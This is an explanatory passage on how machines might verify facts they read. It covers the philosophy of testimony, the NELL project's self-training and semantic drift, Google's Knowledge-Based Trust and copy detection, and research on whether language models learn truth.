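Even good evidence mostly consists of what other people have said or written. As Battersby points out, people know their own date of birth only from their parents or a birth certificate. SAFE likewise checks a fact by reading what someone else has written about it, and that person may be wrong too. The system could look for evidence that this second source is reliable, but that evidence will usually come from a third. At some point it has to rely on a source it hasn't checked or find something it can test for itself.

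Philosophers disagree about whether that trust needs a reason. David Hume held in the eighteenth century that people are right to believe testimony because they have learned from experience that it usually matches the facts. Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally inclined to believe what they hear. He argued that this is good because, if they had to examine every statement first, most of them could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they are told. This is in effect the argument from volume applied to people, but Reid concluded that they should trust by default.

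*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes the modern versions of both positions. Tyler Burge, on Reid's side, holds that people may accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to. The usual objection to Hume's view is that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to know it is generally reliable. Goldman tentatively suggests that even a small child might have checked enough. When an adult talks about the cat, the child can often see both the cat and the adult looking at it, and so can learn that people tend to talk about things they are in a position to know.

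A system that learns only from text can't learn this way, because it never sees the cat. If Hume is right, it needs some other contact with the world before it has good reason to trust what it reads. If Reid is right, it can start by trusting, but this helps little on the web, where it constantly meets reasons for doubt. Goldman notes that default trust doesn't help when two sources contradict each other, because a reader may have some reason to believe either of them but can't believe both.

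Goldman asks how someone who can't judge a subject directly should choose between two experts who disagree. One way is to listen to them argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the listener can't follow the details. This evidence is easy to fake, though, because a well-coached witness or a language model can sound fluent without knowing much.

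The listener can also ask what other experts think. Their agreement counts only if they would be more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. A guru's followers add no evidence to what the guru said, just as nine copies of a news story add none to the original. Qualifications are useful too, but they also rely on other experts' word that someone is competent.

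Financial interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about cancer can use this difference to discount a company's claims about its own drug, though it doesn't show that any particular claim is false.

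Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because outsiders can eventually see whether a prediction was right, even if they couldn't judge it in advance. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, outsiders have some reason to trust that astronomer on questions they can't check, without having to take another astronomer's word for it.

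This gives a text-reading system a way out of the regress, if it can observe outcomes. It could compare weather forecasts with thermometer readings, and use a program to test a mathematical proof or a piece of code. But a source's good record on questions with visible outcomes is weaker evidence of its accuracy on questions without them. Someone planning to deceive the system could report the weather accurately for years and then lie about a disease.

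*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues that outsiders should stop trying to choose between disagreeing experts, partly because choosing won't reliably improve their judgment. This argument seems too pessimistic about sources that have made hundreds of testable predictions. It is more persuasive about a single dispute where the only clues are who sounds better and who has more supporters.

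### Checking only some of it

The natural reply is that a system doesn't need to check everything, just as factories don't test every screw. It could check a random sample, check the claims that matter most, or rate sources and trust the good ones.

Sampling is a cheap way to estimate how much of a corpus is false. If 5% of the claims are false, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of that. This margin is almost the same whether the corpus contains a million claims or 500 billion. At one cent per claim, checking the sample costs $10.

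But the checker's errors matter. With FIRE's error rates from the earlier example, a sample in which 5% of the claims were false would appear to contain about 14% falsehoods. Someone could correct for those error rates if they knew them, or pay people to check the 1,000 claims more carefully. Sampling also estimates how many falsehoods there are but finds only those in the sample, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss a hoax that appeared in two papers.

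Choosing claims by what is at stake works better there, since a medical adviser would look up a disease before telling a patient about it. It also leaves more money for each check. If one claim in 10,000 were important enough to check, FineWeb would contain 50 million such claims. Checking every claim in FineWeb at a hundredth of a cent each would cost $50 million, and the same money would pay for a one-dollar check of each important claim.

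A liar can also exploit this by making a falsehood look important. Huang and colleagues found that checking a false article cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. They warn that alarming, official-looking fakes will take up time fact-checkers need for other work. Cheaper language models don't necessarily lower the ratio, because they also make false articles cheaper to generate.

A system can rate a source by checking a few of its claims, then use that rating to judge everything else the source publishes. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust relied on this approach. It works only to the extent that the checked claims are a good guide to the others.

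Partial checking therefore answers the objection that checking everything would take too many resources. It also largely answers the objection from logic, because a system looking only for important contradictions doesn't have to compare all its beliefs at once. It helps much less with claims that have no accessible evidence. A random sample will include some of these, and even a very high-stakes claim can rest on the word of one person who can't be reached. The checker will be no more able to settle such claims than before.

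More searching doesn't seem to be a substitute for having the evidence. Xie and colleagues forced FIRE to run at least one or two searches on every claim, but this roughly doubled search costs without improving the results. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a checker 293 claims, first with small collections of text that contained the relevant evidence and then with the full collections, including some 20 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points with the full collections, and letting the checker ask follow-up questions and search again did not recover the loss. They used a 9-billion-parameter model. A much stronger one might search more effectively, but it still couldn't find evidence that nobody had written down.

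A system can leave such a claim open and remember that it is open. Current checkers are bad at this. Among Wikipedia claims, Pavlíček and colleagues' checker lost accuracy only on those labeled as not having enough information. They also report that in the second AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims where the right verdict was that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting.

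## NELL, a program that read the web and graded its own beliefs

In January 2010, Tom Mitchell's team at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program designed to read the web around the clock and get better at reading. It was an early self-improving system because each day it trained on conclusions it had reached the day before. It also gave every claim a confidence score and could leave a weak claim undecided, which the fact-checking programs of the 2020s do poorly.

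### How NELL turned text into beliefs

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe the first version. The team gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities, scientists and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for. Each came with 10 to 15 correct examples. After that, NELL worked in rounds of about a day, using four programs that relied on different clues:

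- The pattern learner searched 2 billion sentences for phrases that occur around known examples. If known cities often follow "mayor of", it learned the pattern "mayor of X" and collected whatever else filled the gap.
- The list reader searched the live web for lists and tables containing known examples, and took the other entries.
- The word-form classifier looked only at the name. A name ending in "Peak" is probably a mountain.
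- The rule learner looked for regularities in what NELL already believed. An athlete whose team plays in a league probably plays in that league too.

The rule learner ran only every tenth round, and a person approved or rejected its rules. One rejected rule would have classified any media company that was also a blog as a New York newspaper.

What the programs found were candidate facts, each with a probability. The pattern learner used a simple formula:

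$$p = 1 - 0.5^{c}$$

Here $c$ is the number of learned patterns that pick out the candidate. One pattern gives 0.5, two give 0.75, three give 0.875 and four give about 0.94. The formula assumes that each pattern has an even chance of being wrong, independently of the others. When the linguist Dennis Baron browsed NELL's beliefs for Oxford University Press (2010), he found the belief that metaphors are tools held with 87.5% confidence, the score for three patterns.

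Another program, the Knowledge Integrator, promoted the strongest candidates to beliefs. A candidate qualified if one of the four programs gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several proposed it with less confidence. The programs then retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs before the next round. This version of NELL never removed a belief.

The score ignored who had written the sentences. Google later tried to estimate the trustworthiness of whole websites with a method called Knowledge-Based Trust. Suppose NELL had learned "symptoms of X", "diagnosed with X", "patients with X" and "treatment for X" as patterns for diseases. A single hoax paper containing all four phrases could have given bixonimania a score of 0.94. Copying the paper to ten websites would not have raised the score, because the copies would have matched the same four patterns.

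### Agreement and exclusion

Programs that learn from their own conclusions tend to accumulate errors. A wrong belief becomes a training example, the program learns a bad pattern from it, and the pattern produces more wrong beliefs. Researchers call this semantic drift. NELL's main defense was coupling, or learning many things together so that each limits the mistakes the program can make about the others.

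Coupling relied partly on agreement between programs. If two programs each accept a particular false candidate 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept it only 1% of the time. More than half of the beliefs in NELL's first version had support from at least two programs.

The pattern learner, for example, proposed "spruce beetles" as an arthropod because of the sentences the phrase appeared in, and the list reader did so because of the lists or tables it appeared in. None of NELL's existing beliefs ruled it out, so the Knowledge Integrator promoted it.

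The other part was a set of constraints that the team wrote in advance. Some categories exclude each other. For example, an athlete is a person, so it can't be a city. Suppose NELL already believes that Denver is a city and then reads "Denver scored in the final minute". NELL may use the pattern "X scored in" to propose Denver as an athlete, but the Knowledge Integrator will reject the proposal, no matter how many sports pages use the phrase.

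This rule protects whichever belief NELL promotes first. If NELL had promoted Denver as an athlete before it learned that Denver is a city, the rule would have blocked the correct belief, and the first version had no way to undo the mistake. The rule can also reject a true candidate when a word has two meanings, as "apple" does. A later version separated words from the things they refer to, so "apple" could refer to both a food and a company.

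NELL checked relations in a similar way. It could accept the belief that one thing was a city in another only if the first was at least a candidate city and the second a candidate country. The test was weak, and NELL accepted the belief that Dublin Airport is a city in Ireland.

There is some evidence that the exclusions helped. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports that NELL's 1,000 most confident predictions were more than 95% correct for rivers and body parts, but less than 50% correct for machine learning authors. Many of the people it wrongly included were computer scientists in other fields. The researchers expected NELL to do better if they added a neighboring category, such as authors who study how people use computers. But rivers are also easier to recognize than machine learning specialists, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exclusions.

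### What happened in the first 67 days

NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs in 66 rounds. To estimate how many were right, Carlson and colleagues divided the run into three periods and drew a random sample of 100 beliefs from each. Several people judged the samples and discussed any disagreements. They counted a fact as correct if it had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach. The last column below applies their estimates to all the beliefs in each period.

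| Rounds | Beliefs promoted | Share correct | False beliefs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

With samples of 100, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the first period and 10 for the last, so chance can't explain the decline. Overall, about 74% of the beliefs were correct, and NELL added half of the false ones in the last third of the run.

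Some of the decline would have happened without drift, because a program that relies on repetition finds the most frequently mentioned facts first, and the remaining ones are harder. But Carlson and colleagues also found that NELL's mistakes led it to learn more mistakes.

Accuracy fell much more in some categories than in others. In samples of 25, every new record label was correct in all three periods. For card games, the share correct fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero in the last period, when NELL added 2,472 supposed card games. The decline was largely due to casino spam, which produced entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The spammers were presumably trying to fool search engines rather than NELL.

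NELL's own grades showed little of this. Every belief in the table had either a score above 0.9 from one program or support from several, yet only 57% of the new beliefs from the last period were correct. People had to check a random sample to find out how inaccurate the grades had become.

### The Internet cookies

The best-known case of drift began with a true belief, that cookies are baked goods. The pattern learner used that belief to derive the pattern "X are enabled in", a phrase that web pages use about the small files websites store on a visitor's computer. The pattern matched "persistent cookies", a technical term for some of those files. The word-form classifier should have been a separate check, but it had learned that names ending in "cookies" belong to baked goods, so it also classified persistent cookies as baked goods.

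Carlson and colleagues conclude that the errors of these two programs were not fully independent. The programs looked at different evidence, but both had trained on the same belief about cookies. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than the formula for independent errors implies.

A related mistake spread further. The New York Times reported in October 2010, in a passage reproduced on the blog Moral Machines (2010), that NELL had classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. Because it had read a sentence about deleting Internet cookies, it classified files as a probable baked good too when it read a similar sentence about deleting files. Mitchell told the newspaper that the error "started this whole avalanche of mistakes."

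The exclusion rule could have stopped this if NELL had already believed that files belong to a category that excludes baked goods. According to the Times, NELL apparently lacked the knowledge to correct the mistake. Mitchell removed the error about Internet cookies himself and restarted it.

### How much help it needed

According to the project's own description, quoted by History of Information, NELL ran for about its first six months without human supervision, apart from the approval of rules, and collected roughly a third of a million beliefs. For three quarters of its categories and relations, 90% to 99% of the results were correct. For many of the others, accuracy was between 25% and 60%. Overall, 71% were correct, and the team said it was still trying to understand why NELL got better at some subjects and worse at others.

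In June 2010, the researchers started reviewing NELL's work every few weeks. They spent about five minutes on each category and relation, and labeled the most obvious errors in those NELL was reading badly. NELL then trained on these labels. In a July spot test, about 87% of its beliefs were correct. At five minutes each, reviewing the original 178 categories and relations would take about 15 hours. That was very little human work for a program reading hundreds of millions of pages, but it required someone who could recognize mistakes such as classifying a computer file as food.

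By November 2014, NELL had about 89 million beliefs of varying confidence. It held only 2 million of them, or about 2%, with high confidence, which meant that one program had given the belief a score of at least 0.9 or several had proposed it independently. It kept the rest with lower confidence. By then, it could also delete beliefs.

Mitchell and colleagues tested whether NELL had become better at reading. They took its stored beliefs from ten points in its history, retrained the program on each set, and had each version read the same text. They then judged about 11,000 of the predictions by hand, leaving out any on which NELL had received human feedback. For each of 31 categories and relations, they looked at each version's ten most confident predictions. The latest version got 85% of these right, more than any earlier version.

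NELL did not improve steadily, and the version from round 166 did better than those from rounds 261 to 731. Mitchell and colleagues think this was a temporary benefit of human feedback, because NELL had received 31% of all its feedback in the 67 rounds up to round 166. Over 58 months, people flagged 85,088 of its errors, an average of 2.4 a month for each category or relation.

The later rise is the best evidence for the argument from self-correction, since NELL improved after the heaviest period of human correction had ended. But its developers had meanwhile added new programs, including one that classified images and another that searched the web for further evidence, so NELL's own learning doesn't account for all of the improvement. The 85% figure also covers only NELL's most confident predictions, so it doesn't show how many of the 89 million beliefs were true.

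Some errors remained despite all this. NELL had high confidence that phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", were positions on a sports team. It also kept searching for new countries for a year after it had stopped finding any, because it was poor at monitoring its own progress.

### Whether agreement can measure accuracy

Mitchell and colleagues write that an agent on its own "can at best detect only that it is internally consistent". If its beliefs match what it reads, both may be right, or it may have misread the text in a way that fits its mistaken beliefs.

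They point to work by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) on when consistency can nevertheless reveal accuracy. Take three programs that each answer yes or no to the same question, such as whether a name refers to a city. Program $i$ is wrong with probability $e_i$, and the errors are independent. Two programs agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of names on which they agree is

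$$a_{ij} = (1-e_i)(1-e_j) + e_i e_j$$

which can be rearranged as

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

There is one such equation for each of the three pairs. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves a single unknown:

$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

If every pair agrees on 82% of the names, the right-hand side is 0.64. Each program must then be wrong 10% of the time, provided they all do better than chance. This calculation doesn't require anyone to label which names are cities.

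This estimate is too optimistic if the programs share their errors. Three programs that always make the same mistakes agree on every name, so the formula gives them an error rate of zero. Platanios and colleagues also developed a version that allows for some shared errors, and on 15 of NELL's categories its estimates were within one percentage point of the true accuracy on average. Agreement can therefore be a good measure when the programs make most of their errors independently, but it remains a poor one for mistakes like the one about cookies, which the programs learned from the same belief. Language models that train on their own answers face a similar problem.

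In 2015, Mitchell and colleagues expected that NELL would soon be able to estimate its own accuracy this way. Three years later, the running system still did not include the method.

The project seems to have faded out soon afterward. A maintainer was still answering questions on its public mailing list, *NELL*, in August 2018. In February 2019 a user asked there about an outage, and on March 6 another wrote that the server had been unavailable for a while. NELL's last Twitter posts are also from February 2019. Anyone can still download its beliefs from the website Hugging Face, in Carnegie Mellon University's dataset *nell*.

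## Knowledge-Based Trust, Google's scoring of websites by accuracy

NELL gave a claim the same score whether it came from a medical journal or a casino's advertising page. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google researchers, proposed taking the source into account by rating each website on how often its facts are correct.

Search engines had mostly judged pages by outside signals. Google's PageRank, for example, gives a page a high score if many other high-scoring pages link to it. This measures popularity, so a popular gossip site can score high even if it is inaccurate. A site's Knowledge-Based Trust score is instead the estimated probability that a fact it states, such as someone's nationality, is correct. A site is not penalized for stating only a few facts, as long as they are correct.

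Nobody has a list of correct answers for billions of facts, so the method has to work out at the same time which facts are correct and which sites are accurate.

### Judging claims and sources together

Researchers call this problem truth discovery. Methods for solving it treat a claim as more credible if reliable sources make it, and a source as more reliable if its claims are credible. Because each estimate depends on the other, the method starts with a guess, such as an accuracy of 0.8 for every source. It uses that guess to estimate how credible each claim is, then uses the results to update the accuracy of each source, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

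Suppose a question has one correct answer and $n$ possible wrong ones. A source $s$ with accuracy $A_s$ gives the correct answer with probability $A_s$ and any particular wrong answer with probability $(1-A_s)/n$. The ratio of the two is the weight of its vote:

$$w_s = \frac{nA_s}{1-A_s}$$

If the sources are independent, the weights of those that agree multiply. The probability that answer $v$ is correct is then

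$$P(v) = \frac{\prod_{s \text{ gives } v} w_s}{\sum_{v'} \prod_{s \text{ gives } v'} w_s}$$

where the sum covers every possible answer, and an answer that nobody gives counts as 1. The new accuracy of a source is the average probability of the answers it gave.

In this example, three sites answer three questions. Site A is right every time and the other two are right once each, but this information isn't part of the method's input.

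| Question | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Year people first landed on the Moon | 1969 | 1968 | 1969 |
| Oven temperature for a cake | 350°F | 400°F | 450°F |

Suppose each question has ten possible wrong answers. At an accuracy of 0.8, every vote has a weight of 40, so Canberra's two votes give it 40 × 40 = 1,600, and Sydney's one vote gives it 40. Nine other cities have 1 each. The probability of Canberra is 1,600/1,649, or 0.970, and that of Sydney is 0.024. The calculation is the same for the Moon landing. The three cake temperatures tie at 40/128, or 0.313 each.

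Site A's new accuracy is the average of 0.970, 0.970 and 0.313, which is 0.75. Sites B and C each average 0.970, 0.024 and 0.313, which is 0.44. In the second round, A's vote therefore has a weight of about 30, while B's and C's each have about 7.7, which breaks the tie over the cake.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of site A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy of sites B and C | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
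| Probability of Canberra, and of 1969 | | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Probability of 350°F | | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Probability of 400°F, and of 450°F | | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Further rounds move A's score towards 1 and the other two sites' scores towards one third, which are their true accuracies. The method does this without being given any correct answers. It works here because there are many ways to be wrong, so two careless sites that make mistakes independently will seldom make the same one.

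### Whose mistake it was

A real system has to read the sites first, and it often misreads them. Knowledge-Based Trust took its facts from the Knowledge Vault, a Google project that Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues described in *Knowledge Vault* (2014). Programs called extractors pulled facts from text, tables and other parts of web pages. The Vault stored these facts as triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).

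*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) reports accuracies from 9% to 78% for 12 of the extractors. An extractor might learn that "A, the president of B" means that A has the nationality of B, which fails when B is a company. The researchers found that such errors were far more common than false statements on the pages.

The Knowledge-Based Trust paper illustrates the problem using an example of eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. But because the extractors make many mistakes, they report "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each, and counting reports would produce a tie.

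It would also underrate accurate pages. The first page states only that Obama is American, but one bad extractor reports "Kenya" from it. If the method attributed both values to the page, it would score the page's accuracy at about 0.5, because one value is almost certainly true and the other almost certainly false.

Dong and colleagues therefore added a step that estimates what each page states before judging whether the statement is true. For each extractor, they use how often it finds a fact that is on the page ($R$) and how often it reports one that isn't ($Q$). They multiply the odds that a fact is on the page by $R/Q$ for each extractor that reports it and by $(1-R)/(1-Q)$ for each that doesn't.

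In the example, the best extractor has an $R$ of 0.99 and a $Q$ of 0.01. If it reports a claim from a page, the odds that the page states the claim rise 99-fold, and if it doesn't, they fall by the same factor. The worst extractor has 0.17 for both, so its reports don't change the odds. Two extractors report "Kenya" as Obama's nationality from a page that doesn't mention his nationality. Because the best extractor doesn't report it, the calculated probability that the page states it is only about 7%.

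With the misreadings mostly gone, four pages support "USA" and two support "Kenya". Even if each page has an accuracy of only 0.6, the probability of "USA" is 0.995. The accuracy of a site is then a weighted average over the facts $f$ extracted from it:

$$A = \frac{\sum_f c_f\,p_f}{\sum_f c_f}$$

Here $c_f$ is the probability that the site states the fact, and $p_f$ is the probability that the fact is true. The "Kenya" on the first page has a $c_f$ near zero, so it barely affects the page's score.

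The method also estimates $R$ and $Q$ from the extractions themselves, largely by checking which extractors agree. This has the same weakness as agreement between NELL's programs. Some of Google's extractors used the same tool to decide which person or place a name referred to, so they could make the same mistake.

### What the scores agreed with

By July 2014, 16 extractors had collected 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages. Dong and colleagues scored only the pages and websites with at least five triples that the model judged correctly extracted. This gave them scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, about 6% of the pages and a fifth of the sites. Just over half of the scored sites had an estimated accuracy above 0.8.

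To test the estimates, the researchers compared the extracted facts with Freebase, a public database containing many facts that people had checked. They counted an extracted value as false if Freebase gave a different one for the same item. They left out facts for which Freebase had no value, and included obvious errors, such as a weight of more than 1,000 pounds for an athlete.

Separating the two kinds of error reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. Using the known answers to set the starting accuracies, instead of starting every site at 0.8, reduced it further, to 0.054. This outside knowledge helped more than separating the errors did, but it came from the same set of answers as the test, which may exaggerate its benefit.

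The scores had almost no relation to PageRank in a random sample of 2,000 websites. The researchers also drew 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and checked ten triples from each by hand. They judged 85 of these sites trustworthy, but only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the accurate sites therefore had few links from other sites.

Twelve of the other 15 failed because they had too many trivial facts, such as that the films on a Hindi movie site are in Hindi. The rest had facts off the site's main topic or too many extraction errors. None failed because its facts were false. A liar could easily build a good record by publishing trivial facts.

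Gossip websites were at the other extreme. Of 15 such sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Forums often scored badly too. One answer on Yahoo's question site said that the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales, came from New Zealand. These examples are weaker evidence than the hand check, because half of all scored sites fall in the bottom half and the researchers did not report a similar check of low-scoring sites in general.

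The method also could not have judged a hoax such as bixonimania, because the extractors looked only for facts about things Freebase already listed. It would have scored the preprint server on its other facts, most of which could have been correct.

### When two sites copy the same mistake

In a version of the example with one answer changed, site B also gives 450°F for the cake, because B and C both copied it from the same food blog. The method treats the two sites as independent, so after the first round it gives 450°F a probability of 0.97 and the correct 350°F a probability of 0.02.

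Each site now seems to have two right answers and one wrong one. All three get an accuracy score of 0.65 after the first round and 0.63 after the second, and further rounds will not separate them. Site A gets the same score as the other two sites, even though it is right about everything and they are right only once each.

The result is worse if C copies all three of B's answers, because B and C then outvote A on both the Moon landing and the cake. After one round, the method estimates an accuracy of 0.98 for B and C and 0.35 for A. It ranks the only fully accurate site last and will give that site less weight in the next round.

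Websites often repeat one another's reports. When Knowledge-Based Trust made the news, Bryan Murley, a professor at Eastern Illinois University, said in *True or False?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that he could find 100 to 200 sites with the same information about one television host's firing. A report and its copies should together count once, but the method has to identify which reports are copies.

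### Looking for shared mistakes

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) explains how to detect copying between sites from their answers alone. A shared mistake is much better evidence of copying than a shared true answer, because accurate sites will agree on many true answers without copying, while independent sites will rarely give the same false one.

Their equations show how much better. Take two sites with an accuracy of 0.8 and ten possible wrong answers per question, and suppose that a copier copies 80% of its answers:

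| What the sites do on one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.004 | 0.16 | 40 |
| Give different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

If C copied all three of B's answers, one true and two false, the ratios multiply to about 1,900 in favor of copying. The method then reduces the copier's vote by the probability that it copied. The copier keeps some weight because a site that copies some facts may have found or checked others itself.

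Discounting copied answers can correct the result in the example where B and C copied only the temperature. If the method counts 450°F once, the cake question is tied after the first round. Site A's better record on the other questions then breaks the tie, and 350°F reaches 0.68 in the second round.

But the method would struggle to detect that copying, because a site that copies one false answer and writes everything else itself looks almost independent. B and C share one false answer and differ on the other two questions, so the ratio is only 40 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.6.

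*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) had already described a deeper problem. Detecting copying requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. If the method takes the majority's answers as true, all three answers that C copied from B look like shared truths, and the ratio falls from 1,900 to 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.7. Dong and colleagues warn that a much-copied source can win the first round this way, so they start looking for copying before the method has settled on any answers.

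They tested this on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores, and compared the results with the covers of 100 books. Simple voting gave the right list for 71% of the 100. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing only for copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Being widely copied was not a sign of quality, as a vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58% of the books.

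The 877 bookstores form about 385,000 pairs to compare, while the 5.6 million sites with Knowledge-Based Trust scores form about 16 trillion. Its developers left copy detection at that scale for future work. Comparing mistakes would also miss some copying because, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out, sites that copy from a good source share few mistakes. Such copying does little harm except when the good source is wrong.

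The same problem occurs with language models. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 AI agents built on five models on 160 exam questions. Six of the agents were versions of the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and were right less than half the time. A majority vote of all 13 was right on 62% of the questions, but a standard truth-discovery method was right on only 50% because it rated the six similar agents as the most reliable.

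Discounting agents that shared a model raised accuracy to about 72%. But when Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the strongest agent, the majority vote rose to 81%, while the discounted vote stayed at 71–72%. The discount removed good votes as readily as bad ones. Without correct answers, she could not reliably tell the cases apart using either of the two statistics she tested.

She also tested a method that gives less weight to sources that share mistakes. On another set of questions, she added a group of artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer. The method was right only about 46% of the time, because it had adopted the group's answer as its estimate of the truth. When it had the information that the added agents shared a model, it was right about 86% of the time.

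When she picked the agent that did best on 20 exam questions whose answers she knew, that agent scored about 80% on the exam, better than every method of combining votes she tried.

### Whether Google used it for search

No public evidence shows that Google has used Knowledge-Based Trust to rank search results. When news sites suggested in 2015 that it would, a company spokesperson told Computerworld that "this was research" and that Google had no specific plans to use it in its products. Search Engine Roundtable (2015) reported that John Mueller of Google said the same in March 2015.

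Google's later statements are less consistent. In September 2019, according to Search Engine Roundtable, Danny Sullivan of Google wrote that machines can't tell whether content is accurate and that Google's systems rely on signals of relevance and authority. A month later, his colleague Gary Illyes said yes when asked whether accuracy affects ranking, at least for subjects such as health and money. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2019), he explained that Google tries hard to show trustworthy sources. Google could do this without checking any facts.

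By March 2024, Sullivan was saying that Google has systems that "try to detect if content has reliable information", as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Does Google Search Know What Is Reliable Information* (2024). He did not say how they work. After a leak of internal search documents, Google would not say which of the listed signals it used, according to Search Engine Land's *Google responds to leak*. Google could therefore be using some later version of the method without outsiders knowing.

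Google did not come to rely on facts extracted from the whole web. Dong (2023) writes in *Generations of Knowledge Graphs* that the Knowledge Vault's extractors produced about 100 million facts with a confidence above 90%, when Google's main fact database, the Knowledge Graph, held 18 billion. The Knowledge Graph later grew to more than 500 billion facts. Such databases have drawn mainly on well-maintained structured sources such as Wikipedia's fact boxes. People avoided much of the problem of conflicting sources by deciding in advance which ones to trust. Dong notes that resolving conflicts matters less when a company restricts itself to a few authoritative sources.

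## What language models learn from true and false text

Knowledge-Based Trust scored each website and gave less weight to claims from inaccurate ones. Pretraining uses no such scores, because the loss treats true and false sentences alike. Yet language models answer most simple factual questions correctly, including many on which web pages disagree. Training may somehow favor true statements, or models may just repeat what most pages say.

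### Larger models that repeated more myths

The best-known early evidence suggested that language models repeat false claims from the text they learn from. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that they tested answered, "You smash a mirror." The largest, with 175 billion parameters (weights), answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

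Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the model's training text. A larger model predicts its training text better, so it should produce more imitative falsehoods, and they found that it did. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on trivia questions that were worded in the same way but did not involve a misconception, so size had not made them worse at answering questions in general.

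The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The researchers deliberately made the test hard for GPT-3 by selecting 437 of the questions after discarding any that its largest version consistently got right. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favors small models that give little information. Neither point explains why other families of models showed the same trend on multiple-choice questions.

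This finding describes models from 2021 that had learned mostly by imitating text. Lin and colleagues suggested training models toward a goal other than imitation, and developers soon did. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further on people's ratings of its answers, and WebGPT, which could search the web, scored higher on the test but still well below humans. Nearly every chatbot now gets further training of this kind, so the 2021 trend no longer gives reason to expect larger models to repeat more myths. A high score also means less now, because the questions and answers have been public for five years and a new model may have read them.

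Better scores after further training don't show whether predicting text by itself favors the truth. On the web, true claims differ from false ones in how often they appear, who makes them and how they are written. To isolate the effect of truth, researchers have to build training text in which true and false claims match in all these ways.

### One correct solution and one wrong one

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) generated 5,000 math problems and trained small language models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to them. Each problem appears twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format.

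One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In some training texts the errors are random, so a wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In others, every wrong solution to the same type of problem follows one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5. A coherent falsehood is a set of false statements that follow one consistent rule or story.

Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gives the correct solution and one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this comparison is biased. Suppose a problem has 12 possible random errors, the average in his main test, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The correct solution gets the higher probability in every comparison, although the model has no preference for it.

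He therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have generated for the problem:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The model in the example gets a share of 50%. A model that has memorized the text also gets 50%, because it splits its probability equally between the correct solution and the one error it has seen. A share above 50% means the model gives the correct solution more probability than its frequency in the text.

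| Parameters | Comparisons won by the correct solution, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
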